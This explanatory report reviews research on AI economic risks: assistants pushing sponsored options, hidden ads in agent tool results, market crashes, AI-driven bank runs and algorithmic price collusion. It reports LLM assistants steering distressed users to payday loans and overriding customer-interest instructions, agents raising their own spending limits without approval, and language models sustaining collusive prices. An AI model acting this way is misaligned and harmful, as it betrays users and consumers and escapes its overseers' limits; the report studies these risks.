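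The starting figure of 46.9% is uncertain because another model classified each reply by what it recommended. GPT-4o classified 47% of the replies as sponsored recommendations, while GPT-4o-mini classified 71% of the same replies that way. The effect of the customer's request hardly depended on which model classified the replies.

Companies can't rely on a simple instruction to stop assistants from favoring sponsored options. When Wu and colleagues told the assistants to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

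The most worrying result concerns payday loans, small, expensive loans that people typically take out when short of money. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote three payday lenders and then had a customer describe financial distress. The ten open models mentioned a lender or this type of loan in 958 of 1,000 replies, and two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts are based on keywords, so they can include warnings against a loan, though a check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare. The researchers didn't test whether customers could stop these promotions by asking. In their view, neither being better informed nor using price-comparison sites would protect a customer in financial distress, so developers must train models to refuse.

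### Where assistants carry ads now

Maier and colleagues report that in May 2025 Google brought ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and that by December it had extended them to eleven more countries. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ads were reportedly earning money at an annual rate of about $100 million.

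*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Lurie and colleagues which found that ChatGPT shows ads below its answer, separate from the generated text. The flight experiments instead put the sponsor in the model's instructions, where it could affect the advice itself. Their results therefore apply more directly to a shopping or travel assistant with such instructions than to ChatGPT at the time of the audit.

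US and EU law also require advertising to be disclosed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent or impartial. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to label ads and to tell users on whose behalf each ad is shown and why they are seeing it.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep ads separate from the model's answer even when they appear in the middle of it. The model writes its answer without any ads. Advertisers submit finished ads in advance and bid on broad topics such as hotels or airlines. The platform estimates how well each topic fits each gap between passages and multiplies the bid by that estimate. If an airline bids $2, a gap after a paragraph on getting to New York might have a 70% fit and be worth $1.40, while a gap after the restaurant tips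 might have a 5% fit and be worth 10 cents. The platform can check and label every ad beforehand, and advertisers never see the conversation.

This design keeps the ad from changing the answer. The owner still has an interest in answers that create valuable gaps, and a company could train its model to bring up travel more often. Users may object anyway. In an April 2025 survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues, 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. The sample was small, and people may feel differently if the alternative is a subscription.

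Labels also affect where people want the ad. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare answers that were identical except for the position of an ad, and collected more than 18,000 judgments across 258 conversations. The ads were labelled as sponsored in one condition and unlabelled in the other. Readers tended to prefer positions where the ad was less visible, and labelling moved their preference towards the end of the answer. A platform that labels its ads therefore has to choose between annoying users and putting the ad where fewer people will notice it.

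The readers knew they were judging ads, so the experiment can't show how often people mistake an unlabelled ad for advice. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, an earlier user study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found that people often fail to recognise ads in chatbot answers even when the answer discloses them.

Ai and colleagues also asked eight leading models to make the same judgments as the human readers. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two answers swapped order. This is another reason to be cautious about El and Zou's simulated shoppers, although choosing a product is a different task.

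### Ads that an AI agent reads first

An AI agent comparing laptops can query an outside tool, such as a product search, and read the results without showing them to its user. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. If the tool's operator puts a paid item in the results, the user learns that it is an ad only if the agent passes that information on.

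Pouryousef and colleagues surveyed 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of ads on 579 (0.57%). When they sent test queries, 226 servers returned ads. Only 9.3% of those ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Stating an intention to buy in a query changed many of the ads but not whether a given tool disclosed them.

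Operators who label ads could lose business to those who don't. Earlier experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues summarise found that agents are less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". On about half of the 226 servers, the operators inserted the ads themselves, so rules that bind only advertising networks would not cover many of these servers. The researchers propose adding a standard field to MCP results with the advertiser's name, the reason the item appears and the link's destination. The user's app could then display this information whatever the agent writes.

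For now the practice looks rare, and much of it is fairly mild. Most of the ads the researchers could trace to an operator were commission links, which may be attached to results the tool would have returned anyway. Only 197 ads, on nine servers, were sponsored items the operator had added. But the survey counted servers rather than users, and one popular shopping tool could reach more people than thousands of obscure ones. It also left out servers that require a login.

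### How persuasive is a conversation?

This matters more if models are good at changing what people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

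The researchers then tested real donations by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus, which was 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers achieved (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence more per person. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because people gave up money they could have kept.

AI-written ads may not be equally effective. The participants had a whole conversation, while the typical ad in Ai and colleagues' experiment was 25 words long, and most people can scroll past an ad in a second. Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than spending £60 of one's own money on a coat. A shop has to compete with other shops, which may use the same models. The canvassers also had to work in text, and they may have gained most of their experience in other ways.

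The closest commercial equivalent would be an assistant that talks with a customer at length and earns money if the customer buys. The flight studies come close to this, but their customers were simulated, so they measure what the assistants recommended but not how many people would have paid for the more expensive ticket.

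## Can trading programs destabilise markets without anyone intending it?

Trading programs that react to one another can move a whole market within minutes, as they did in the flash crash of May 2010, whereas an ad auction mostly harms people one at a time.

### How one sale fed on itself in 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large US mutual fund set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market. E-Minis are *futures*, contracts to trade at a later date, and their price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), by a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), valued the contracts at over $4 billion. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) jointly investigated what followed and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC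 and SEC, 2010) that September.

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. The rule used volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers, since a busy market can usually absorb a bigger sale. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly, as often happens among *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds before selling it.

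Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, it sells 900 in the next. Fast traders buy them and trade contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000 a minute. The program then sells 4,500, even though no new buyers have entered the market.

Whether this settles down depends on how many trades each sale sets off. Let V be the volume per minute, B the number of contracts that would trade without the program, and *m* the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, counting the sale itself. The volume settles where:

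V = B + m × 0.09V, which gives V = B ÷ (1 − 0.09m)

With B at 10,000, the results are:

| Trades per contract sold (m) | Volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | Keep growing |

Above roughly 11 trades per contract, volume does not level off. Each minute's sales exceed the last until the order runs out or something interrupts it. A real market is far more complicated than this formula, but the formula shows why an instruction to stop selling below a certain price would have helped, because the program could then have stopped regardless of volume.

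The investigators found that fast traders exchanged about 140,000 contracts after the first sales, but their combined net holdings rarely exceeded 3,000. Mother Jones (2010) quotes their description of a "hot-potato" effect, in which the traders kept buying and reselling because too few longer-term buyers had appeared. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a second shortage of buyers then developed in individual stocks. Some 8,000 shares and funds lost up to 15% within minutes before rebounding, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, but the rebound did not help anyone who had sold at the bottom.

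Euromoney also reports that not everyone in the business accepted the hot-potato explanation. Chilton himself blamed no single cause. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were already scarce when the big sale began. The timing of the program's sales supports his view. By 2:45 p.m., around the low point, it had sold about 35,000 contracts, so it must have sold the other 40,000 afterwards, as prices recovered. The same rule therefore did much less damage once buyers had returned.

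### Knight Capital's forgotten code

One firm's faulty software can also harm a market. Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was updating the system that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

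When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without tracking which ones it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the opening, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers.

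Neither case involved modern AI. The 2010 program followed one fixed instruction, and Knight's server ran old code that should not have been there. The flash crash is good evidence that simple programs can destabilise a market by reacting to one another, but it provides little evidence about whether programs that learn would do so more often. A learning program might have slowed its selling as the price fell, or it might have learned to sell before everyone else did. Knight's case mainly shows how quickly a fault can cause losses. The firm lost roughly $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the fault, and more capable software would not make a careless update safer. Knight bore most of the cost itself, which gave other brokers a strong reason to check their own servers.

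### What a trading halt can and cannot stop

Exchanges try to contain such episodes with *circuit breakers*, rules that pause trading when prices move too far. In 2010 the exchange that runs the E-Mini paused trading in it for five seconds near the bottom of the crash, and the price then began to recover. The circuit breaker for the whole stock market did not trigger, because it required a 10% fall and the market fell slightly less than that.

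US exchanges later tightened their rules. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close now stops trading for 15 minutes, and so does a 13% fall. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Each stock also has a price band based on its average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

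A pause in trading gives people time to find out whether there is any real news and to put in orders to buy. It can also stop the feedback, because a program that sells 9% of the last minute's volume sells nothing after a minute without trading. But a pause can't create buyers when the bad news is true, and it may push the selling into a related market that stays open. *Asset Valuations*, a chapter of the US Federal Reserve's November 2025 report on financial stability, says that circuit breakers can help if exchanges use them simultaneously across related markets.

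A circuit breaker with a badly chosen threshold can speed up a fall in prices, because traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities dropped it that night.

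Circuit breakers also do little about a firm like Knight, whose faulty orders included both purchases and sales and were spread over many stocks. A firm like this needs its own limits, such as a maximum position that its trading system cannot exceed.

### When many traders use the same model

The Federal Reserve's chapter describes traditional trading algorithms as fast but rigid. Newer systems can learn from experience, adapt to current conditions and read text such as news reports. For now, their complexity makes them slower, so they don't suit every kind of trading. Most uses of AI in trading build on established techniques. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025), in *AI and Central Banking*, likewise observed that financial firms had mostly adopted AI to make their operations more efficient.

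The main worry about learning systems is *herding*, in which many traders or programs make the same trade because they copy one another or rely on similar models and data. Barr discussed the second cause in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he was concerned about traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that he warned such traders might all react to the same news at once and cause violent price swings.

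When funds share a trading model, their sales can fall on the same days. Suppose 100 funds each sell $10 million of shares on one day in ten. If they decide independently, about ten funds sell on a typical day, and more than 20 sell on fewer than one day in 1,000. If they all follow the same model, they sell $1 billion in total on one day in ten and nothing on the other days. Average daily sales are $100 million in both cases, and a regulator who examined any one fund would see no difference.

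It is unclear how likely firms are to end up with the same model. The Federal Reserve's chapter notes that the high cost of building large models may push smaller firms towards the same few suppliers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns of heavy reliance on a few outside providers, though it treats this as an operational risk. But cheap access to AI could bring in new firms with different strategies. Traders also have a strong incentive to differ, because a trade that everybody makes soon stops being profitable. The same incentive may limit collusion between learning programs.

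Earlier evidence on trading algorithms is mixed. In *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability* (2025), Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, cites research in which fast programs responding to a common signal caused excess volatility and wrong prices, and other studies in which they helped prices reflect new information without adding volatility. When many programs buy a share on an exchange where it is underpriced and sell it on one where it is overpriced, their trades are highly correlated, but they bring the two prices together.

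### Do language models follow the crowd?

AI might also steady markets if it is less prone than people to panic or to chase a rising price. To test this, Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, with language models in place of the human traders (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025).

In the basic version of these experiments, an asset will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal odds. Traders act in turn. Each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. Suppose the first two traders got good hints and bought, and the price has risen to $84 because two good hints make the chance of a $100 payout 84%. The third trader gets a bad hint. All three hints together put the chance at 70%, so the asset is worth $70 to her and she should sell.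 If she buys because the others bought, she is herding, and she overpays by $14. The price also becomes less informative, because later traders can't learn her hint from what she did.

The language models made more rational decisions than people had, and relied more on their private information. Cook says in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (2026) that this could mean fewer price bubbles caused by investors following the crowd. But Hansen and Lee also found that the models could be led to herd when explicitly told to maximise profit, in settings where herding was profitable. A trading firm would presumably give its software that instruction. The models had also picked up some human biases.

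A stylised experiment can't reproduce a market in which firms borrow heavily, face sudden demands for cash and adjust their software after a loss. This one also tests only herding that comes from copying. Its traders receive different hints, so those who trust their own information will often disagree. A hundred funds that use one model to read the same news have, in effect, the same hint, so they would all sell together even if each ignored the crowd completely, as a rational trader should. The experiment is therefore modest evidence against the fear that traders will copy each other, but it provides very little evidence about the fear Barr described.

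For now, firms also face practical limits on letting a language model make trades. Cook said in a 2025 speech that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had reminded its members that they must be able to explain and reproduce every decision their algorithms make there. A firm would struggle to meet that rule with a language model that gives different answers to the same question. Cook thinks such requirements may limit how far firms use these models to execute trades directly. The requirements would do less to stop a firm's human traders from all asking the same model for advice.

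### Faster bank runs

Herding could do more damage in banking than in the stock market. A bank keeps only part of its customers' money in cash and lends or invests most of the rest. If too many customers withdraw at once, it can run out of cash even if its loans and investments are sound. Until now, each customer has had to notice a problem, decide what to do and make the transfer. Barr warned in Milan that AI agents could detect a better interest rate or a sign of instability and move the money at once. According to Infobae, he thought that if many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank or its regulators could respond.

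Suppose a bank has $8 billion in cash and can raise another $3 billion an hour by borrowing or selling bonds. Its customers want to withdraw $20 billion. The bank can pay everyone if they withdraw the money steadily over ten hours, but if they all try to withdraw it within ten minutes, the bank has only about $8.5 billion available and can't pay the rest. An AI agent that withdraws money quickly may serve its own customer well, but it harms customers whose agents are slower and people who borrow from the bank.

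BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* compares Barr's scenario with a partial precedent, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when mobile banking and social media sped up withdrawals. Customers took out $42 billion in one day, without AI agents. The bank had already suffered large losses on its bonds, and an unusual number of its customers had balances above the limit for deposit insurance. Most households have balances below the limit and so have little reason to flee a weak bank, but insurance doesn't remove their reason to move their money for a better interest rate. Agents that find better rates would also benefit savers, many of whom now earn very little interest because switching is a nuisance.

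Stock market circuit breakers don't cover bank deposits, and a bank that froze withdrawals would probably frighten customers who had been calm. Barr instead proposed strict authentication, proof that the customer consented to each action, and technical limits on what an agent can do. Asking the customer to approve each transfer would restore some of the delay that agents remove, but it would also make agents much less convenient. Technical limits would have to be outside the agent's control. BTC-ECHO reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten models with digital wallets, and nine of them could raise their own spending limits without a person's approval.

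Barr also said that large banks had already found agents attempting transactions in customers' accounts, and that the banks couldn't confirm who had authorised them. He didn't name the banks or say how often this happened. His remarks are evidence that agents have reached bank accounts, but not that they have moved enough money to threaten a bank.

### What the Federal Reserve's warnings are about

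Three days before Barr's speech, the Federal Reserve published its November 2026 report on financial stability. Schroeder (2026) writes in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* that 87% of the people surveyed for the report named AI as a salient risk, up from 50% in spring 2026. The Federal Reserve had recorded 9% in spring 2025 and 30% that autumn.

The survey had only 23 respondents, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), so 87% is 20 people. The spring figure was 10 out of 20 people, based on the number of contacts in the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. The respondents work at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms, and the Federal Reserve doesn't present their answers as its own opinion. They know the industry well and their concern has clearly grown, but they were naming risks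 rather than reporting losses.

They also worried mostly about things other than trading programs. According to Schroeder, they cited cyberattacks, complicated ways of financing AI companies and the chance that disappointing AI profits would set off a broad fall in share prices. The last two are worries about AI as an investment. Investors could pay too much for shares in chipmakers and data centres even if people made every trade by hand, as they overpaid for telecommunications companies in the late 1990s. According to Mint, the risk that similar AI models will synchronise trades is a separate point in the Federal Reserve's own analysis.

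If AI shares fell sharply, programs that sell into a falling market could deepen the fall, as could funds that had to sell to repay money they had borrowed to invest. TNOnline's *Fed* (2026) reports that Barr was more worried about forced sales by heavily indebted hedge funds than about direct losses on AI companies' debt, because the amount of debt behind the boom was still limited.

Neither the Federal Reserve's 2025 chapter nor Cook's two speeches identify any market disruption that an official inquiry has attributed to AI. Markets came under severe strain in April 2025, and the chapter says US government bonds became harder to trade than at almost any time on record. Cook's account of that month concerns hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to bet on small price differences between government bonds and related contracts. Prices moved against one popular version of the bet, and funds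 had to unwind it. She doesn't mention AI as a cause.

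## Can pricing and trading software learn to collude?

Programs that react to one another can send prices tumbling, as in the flash crash. They may also hold prices steady above the competitive level. When learning software does this without an agreement between people, it is called *algorithmic collusion*.

Collusion is hard to keep up because a company can make more by cheating. Suppose two ferry companies each make $100 a day when they compete and $140 when both charge high fares. If one undercuts the other slightly, it takes most of the passengers and makes $170 that day. The high fares last only if each company expects its rival to respond to a cut. If the rival cuts its own fares for the next three days, and both companies make $110 a day, the company that cheated gains $30 on the first day and loses $90 over the next three. People who run cartels usually meet to settle these arrangements.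 The worry is that two pricing programs might arrive at the same arrangement by trial and error.

### Two programs and a table of prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning from experience. A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, here the prices that both firms charged last time, and each column is a price the program could charge next. The cell where they meet holds an estimate of all the profit, now and later, that would follow from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program corrects the cell it has just used:

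new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α controls how fast new results replace old ones, and δ controls how much future profit counts. Suppose α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If a cell holds $100, the round brings in $6 and the best cell in the new situation holds $102, the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (6 + 0.95 × 102), or about $100.44. The program picks prices at random at first, but over time it picks the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

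In the main experiment, two programs sold similar products in a simulated market and chose from 15 prices. That gave each of them a table of 225 rows and 3,375 cells. They started with no knowledge of the market and couldn't communicate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result with an index:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under competition and 1 when the firms earn as much as if a single owner set both prices. If the ferry companies could make at most $150 a day each, their $140 would give a Δ of (140 − 100) ÷ (150 − 100) = 0.8. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs reached an average Δ between 0.7 and 0.9.

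The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for instance, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the first cut. The undercutting program's total profit was 3–4% lower than if it had left its price alone, and undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which a simple drift back to their usual prices would not explain.

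Two further checks support the idea that punishment kept prices high. When the programs had no memory, and so couldn't respond to a rival's price cut, their profits stayed close to the competitive level. Profits were also close to that level when the programs were set to give future profits little weight. With δ at 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16, and about 0.12 of that could be due to the gaps between the 15 available prices.

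### Would this happen outside a simulation?

At the middle of the range of settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average before their behaviour settled, which would take about eight years if a shop changed its prices every five minutes, day and night. But Calvano and colleagues argue that profits start to rise well before then, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new rivals. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old rival. Δ then recovered almost to its old level, in less than a tenth of the time the original training took.

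The result also depends on the market. Δ was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, still well above the competitive level. Giving one firm much lower costs reduced Δ only modestly. Collusion weakened most when a competitor entered and left at random. Δ then fell below 0.6, the punishments became mild, and undercutting was often profitable. Real markets also have entrants, as well as many other disturbances that the experiment tested only one at a time or left out.

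Whether pricing programs collude also depends on their settings. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. Calvano's programs settled only once they had almost stopped experimenting. A firm whose costs and customers keep changing needs to keep experimenting, because its old estimates go out of date. A review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, although most of the experiments rely on it.

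Collusion may also be easier between programs of the same kind. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a test in which a faster-learning program exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a newer kind of learning program that can set any price instead of choosing from a short list. In the runs that succeeded, these programs also rewarded high prices and punished low ones, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to Q-learning. However, both firms used the same type of program.

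### High prices without collusion

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing undercutting. Pricing programs can also reach high prices because they learned badly. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs without memory held back output even more than programs with memory. A program without memory can't punish a rival, so those programs had probably failed to find their best strategy.

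Which explanation is right matters in practice, because a firm whose program overcharges by mistake is losing money and has a reason to replace it. If punishment keeps prices up, neither firm can gain by changing course alone. In Calvano's representative setting, about half the sessions ended with both programs doing the best they could against each other. On average, a program fell only 0.2% short of its best possible profit, so a smarter rival would have had little to exploit.

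*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) disputes whether the price cuts in Calvano's experiment work as punishment. It points to other studies in which programs reached high prices without being able to punish, including one where two programs made matching errors in their estimates because they were learning at the same time. The evidence for punishment in Calvano's experiment still looks good, because prices fell towards the competitive level when the programs couldn't remember past prices or didn't value future profits. But a study that reports only high prices can't show that its programs were colluding in the economists' sense, though customers pay the same high prices either way.

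### How trading programs could share a profit

Trading programs can complete a million rounds in perhaps days, compared with years for a shop's pricing program. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated learning programs that trade on private information about what an asset is worth. Such traders face a version of the ferry companies' problem. If their information shows that a $10 share is worth $12, heavy buying by any one of them pushes the price towards $12 and reduces the profit for all. They make more in total if each buys cautiously, but each can increase its own profit by buying more. The simulated traders earned profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

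The trading programs learned to collude in two ways. In the first, they learned to punish cheating. They can't see each other's orders, but they can see the price. If it moves unusually far, they all trade aggressively for a while, which wipes out the gain from having bought too much. This works only when an unusual price is a reliable sign of cheating. Dou and colleagues found this behavior when there was little random trading to obscure that sign and when many of the other investors gave little weight to information about the asset's value.

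The other way was a shared error in learning, which they call *over-pruning*. Suppose a cautious order earns $10, while a bold one earns either $4 or $20 with equal chance, for an average of $12. A program whose first bold order earns $20 will place more of them and eventually learn the true average. A program whose first bold order earns $4 may rate bold orders as worse than cautious ones and stop placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct its estimate. When many programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously, and each profits from the others' caution.

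In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues found that the learning error persists even in markets where prices already reflect most information and punishment no longer works. They warn that prices may become less informative and shares harder to trade, which they attribute to "both artificial intelligence and stupidity". Slow or noisy learning helps raise the programs' profits here, although it is usually a reason to doubt that programs can collude.

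Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. That is a fair objection to the word, especially for the over-pruning programs, which don't coordinate at all, but it doesn't show that other investors would be unharmed. A more serious limit is that these are simulations with a fixed set of traders. In a real market, the profit that the cautious programs pass up would attract newcomers, and one with the same information could trade to capture it.

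### Why the rules of an ad auction matter

Programs that bid for advertising space can collude by bidding too little, which reduces the revenue of the website or platform that sells the space. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compared Q-learning bidders in *first-price* auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, and *second-price* auctions, where the winner pays the next-highest bid. The bidders often settled on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones.

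To see why, suppose a slot is worth $1 to each of two programs and both bid 30 cents. Each wins half the time and makes an average of 35 cents per auction. Now suppose one of them tries a higher bid.

| New bid | Profit, first-price | Profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents (no change) | 35 cents | 35 cents |
| 31 cents | 69 cents | 70 cents |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | 70 cents |
| 80 cents | 20 cents | 70 cents |

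Under the second-price rule, every higher bid wins the slot for 30 cents, so almost any experiment teaches the program to bid more. Under the first-price rule, bids above 65 cents do worse than keeping the current bid, so about half of the higher bids the program tries look like mistakes. A first-price winner can also save money by lowering its bid slightly, which pulls bids down again, while a second-price winner saves nothing by doing so.

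A simple remedy, at least for these programs, is for the auctioneer to tell each bidder the lowest bid that would have won. The program can then work out what every other bid would have earned and correct all its estimates at once. When the programs had this information, their bids in the first-price auction rose to highly competitive levels. Google gave bidders this information when it moved its advertising auctions to the first-price rule. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) cautions that the low bids appeared with particular versions of Q-learning and identical bidders, so ad sellers shouldn't assume that every first-price auction loses money this way.

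### Language models skip the training

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a separate copy of GPT-4 set prices for each of the two firms in a market modelled on Calvano's. In each of 300 rounds, each copy received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices and results, and its own notes from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also software.

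Prices settled well above the competitive level, and how far above depended on a few words in the model's instructions, or *prompt*. One version told the model to explore different strategies but avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and reminded it that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The first version led to substantially higher prices, some of them above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopoly's. When the researchers asked whether a lower price sells more, models with either prompt answered yes every time, so the reminder hadn't supplied missing knowledge but seems to have shifted the model's focus.

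Fish and colleagues also told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion because punishment comes later. In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds, with Δ calculated from their profit figures.

| | Price | Profit per firm | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
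| GPT-4, reminded about undercutting | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, reminded, and told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, told to protect profitability | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

The instruction about earlier profits made almost no difference. The models' notes mentioned price wars more often, possibly because the prompt mentioned the future at all. GPT-5.2 stayed well above the competitive price but fell further short of monopoly profit than GPT-4 had with the same prompt. Its median profit was 29.19, which gives a Δ of 0.60, so some poor runs probably pulled the average down. In a separate 2025 study, Fish and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

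Part of the explanation is that the models tried to avoid price wars. To test this, the researchers went back to an early round and replaced a model's notes with a sentence warning against a price war. When the model chose again, it set a substantially higher price. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. But avoiding price wars can't be the whole explanation, because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned one. Each model also tended to follow its rival's price cuts and rises for several rounds, a pattern of punishment and reward.

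Both firms charged more than the competitive price even when one used the first prompt and the other used the reminder about undercutting. The firm with the reminder charged less than its rival and earned more. The rival would have had a good reason to rewrite its prompt, but could not do so in the experiment. Both firms also still used the same model, GPT-4.

The models could also keep prices low in auctions. When the prompt stressed that lower bids save money, two GPT-4 bidders each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, so the winner paid about 77 cents for something worth $1. When the prompt stressed that higher bids win more often, the winner paid almost the full dollar. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made Q-learning bidders compete, but the GPT-4 bidders had this information too, so that remedy may not work for language models.

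Firms that sell several products can also avoid competing by dividing the products among themselves. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models did this in a simulated market where firms choose how much of each good to produce.

These results remove the objection about training time, but they don't show that any company's prices have risen because of a language model. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but a tool that sets fares for an airline may work differently from a chatbot asked to pick a price.

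### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to the stations' margins, the gap between what they charge for fuel and what it costs them.

No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available. Stations might have adopted it because their margins were already about to rise, so the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A head office that signs up for the whole chain is unlikely to be reacting to local conditions at one station.

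They compared stations that had no local competitor with stations that had at least one. They also compared two-station markets in which neither, one or both stations had adopted the software. The percentages come from the 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors.

| Type of local market | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station | None |
| More than one station | +9% |
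| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

The published version reaches the same conclusion and extends it to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software. A 28% increase in margin is much smaller than a 28% increase in price. A station that had been making 8 cents a litre would now make about 10.

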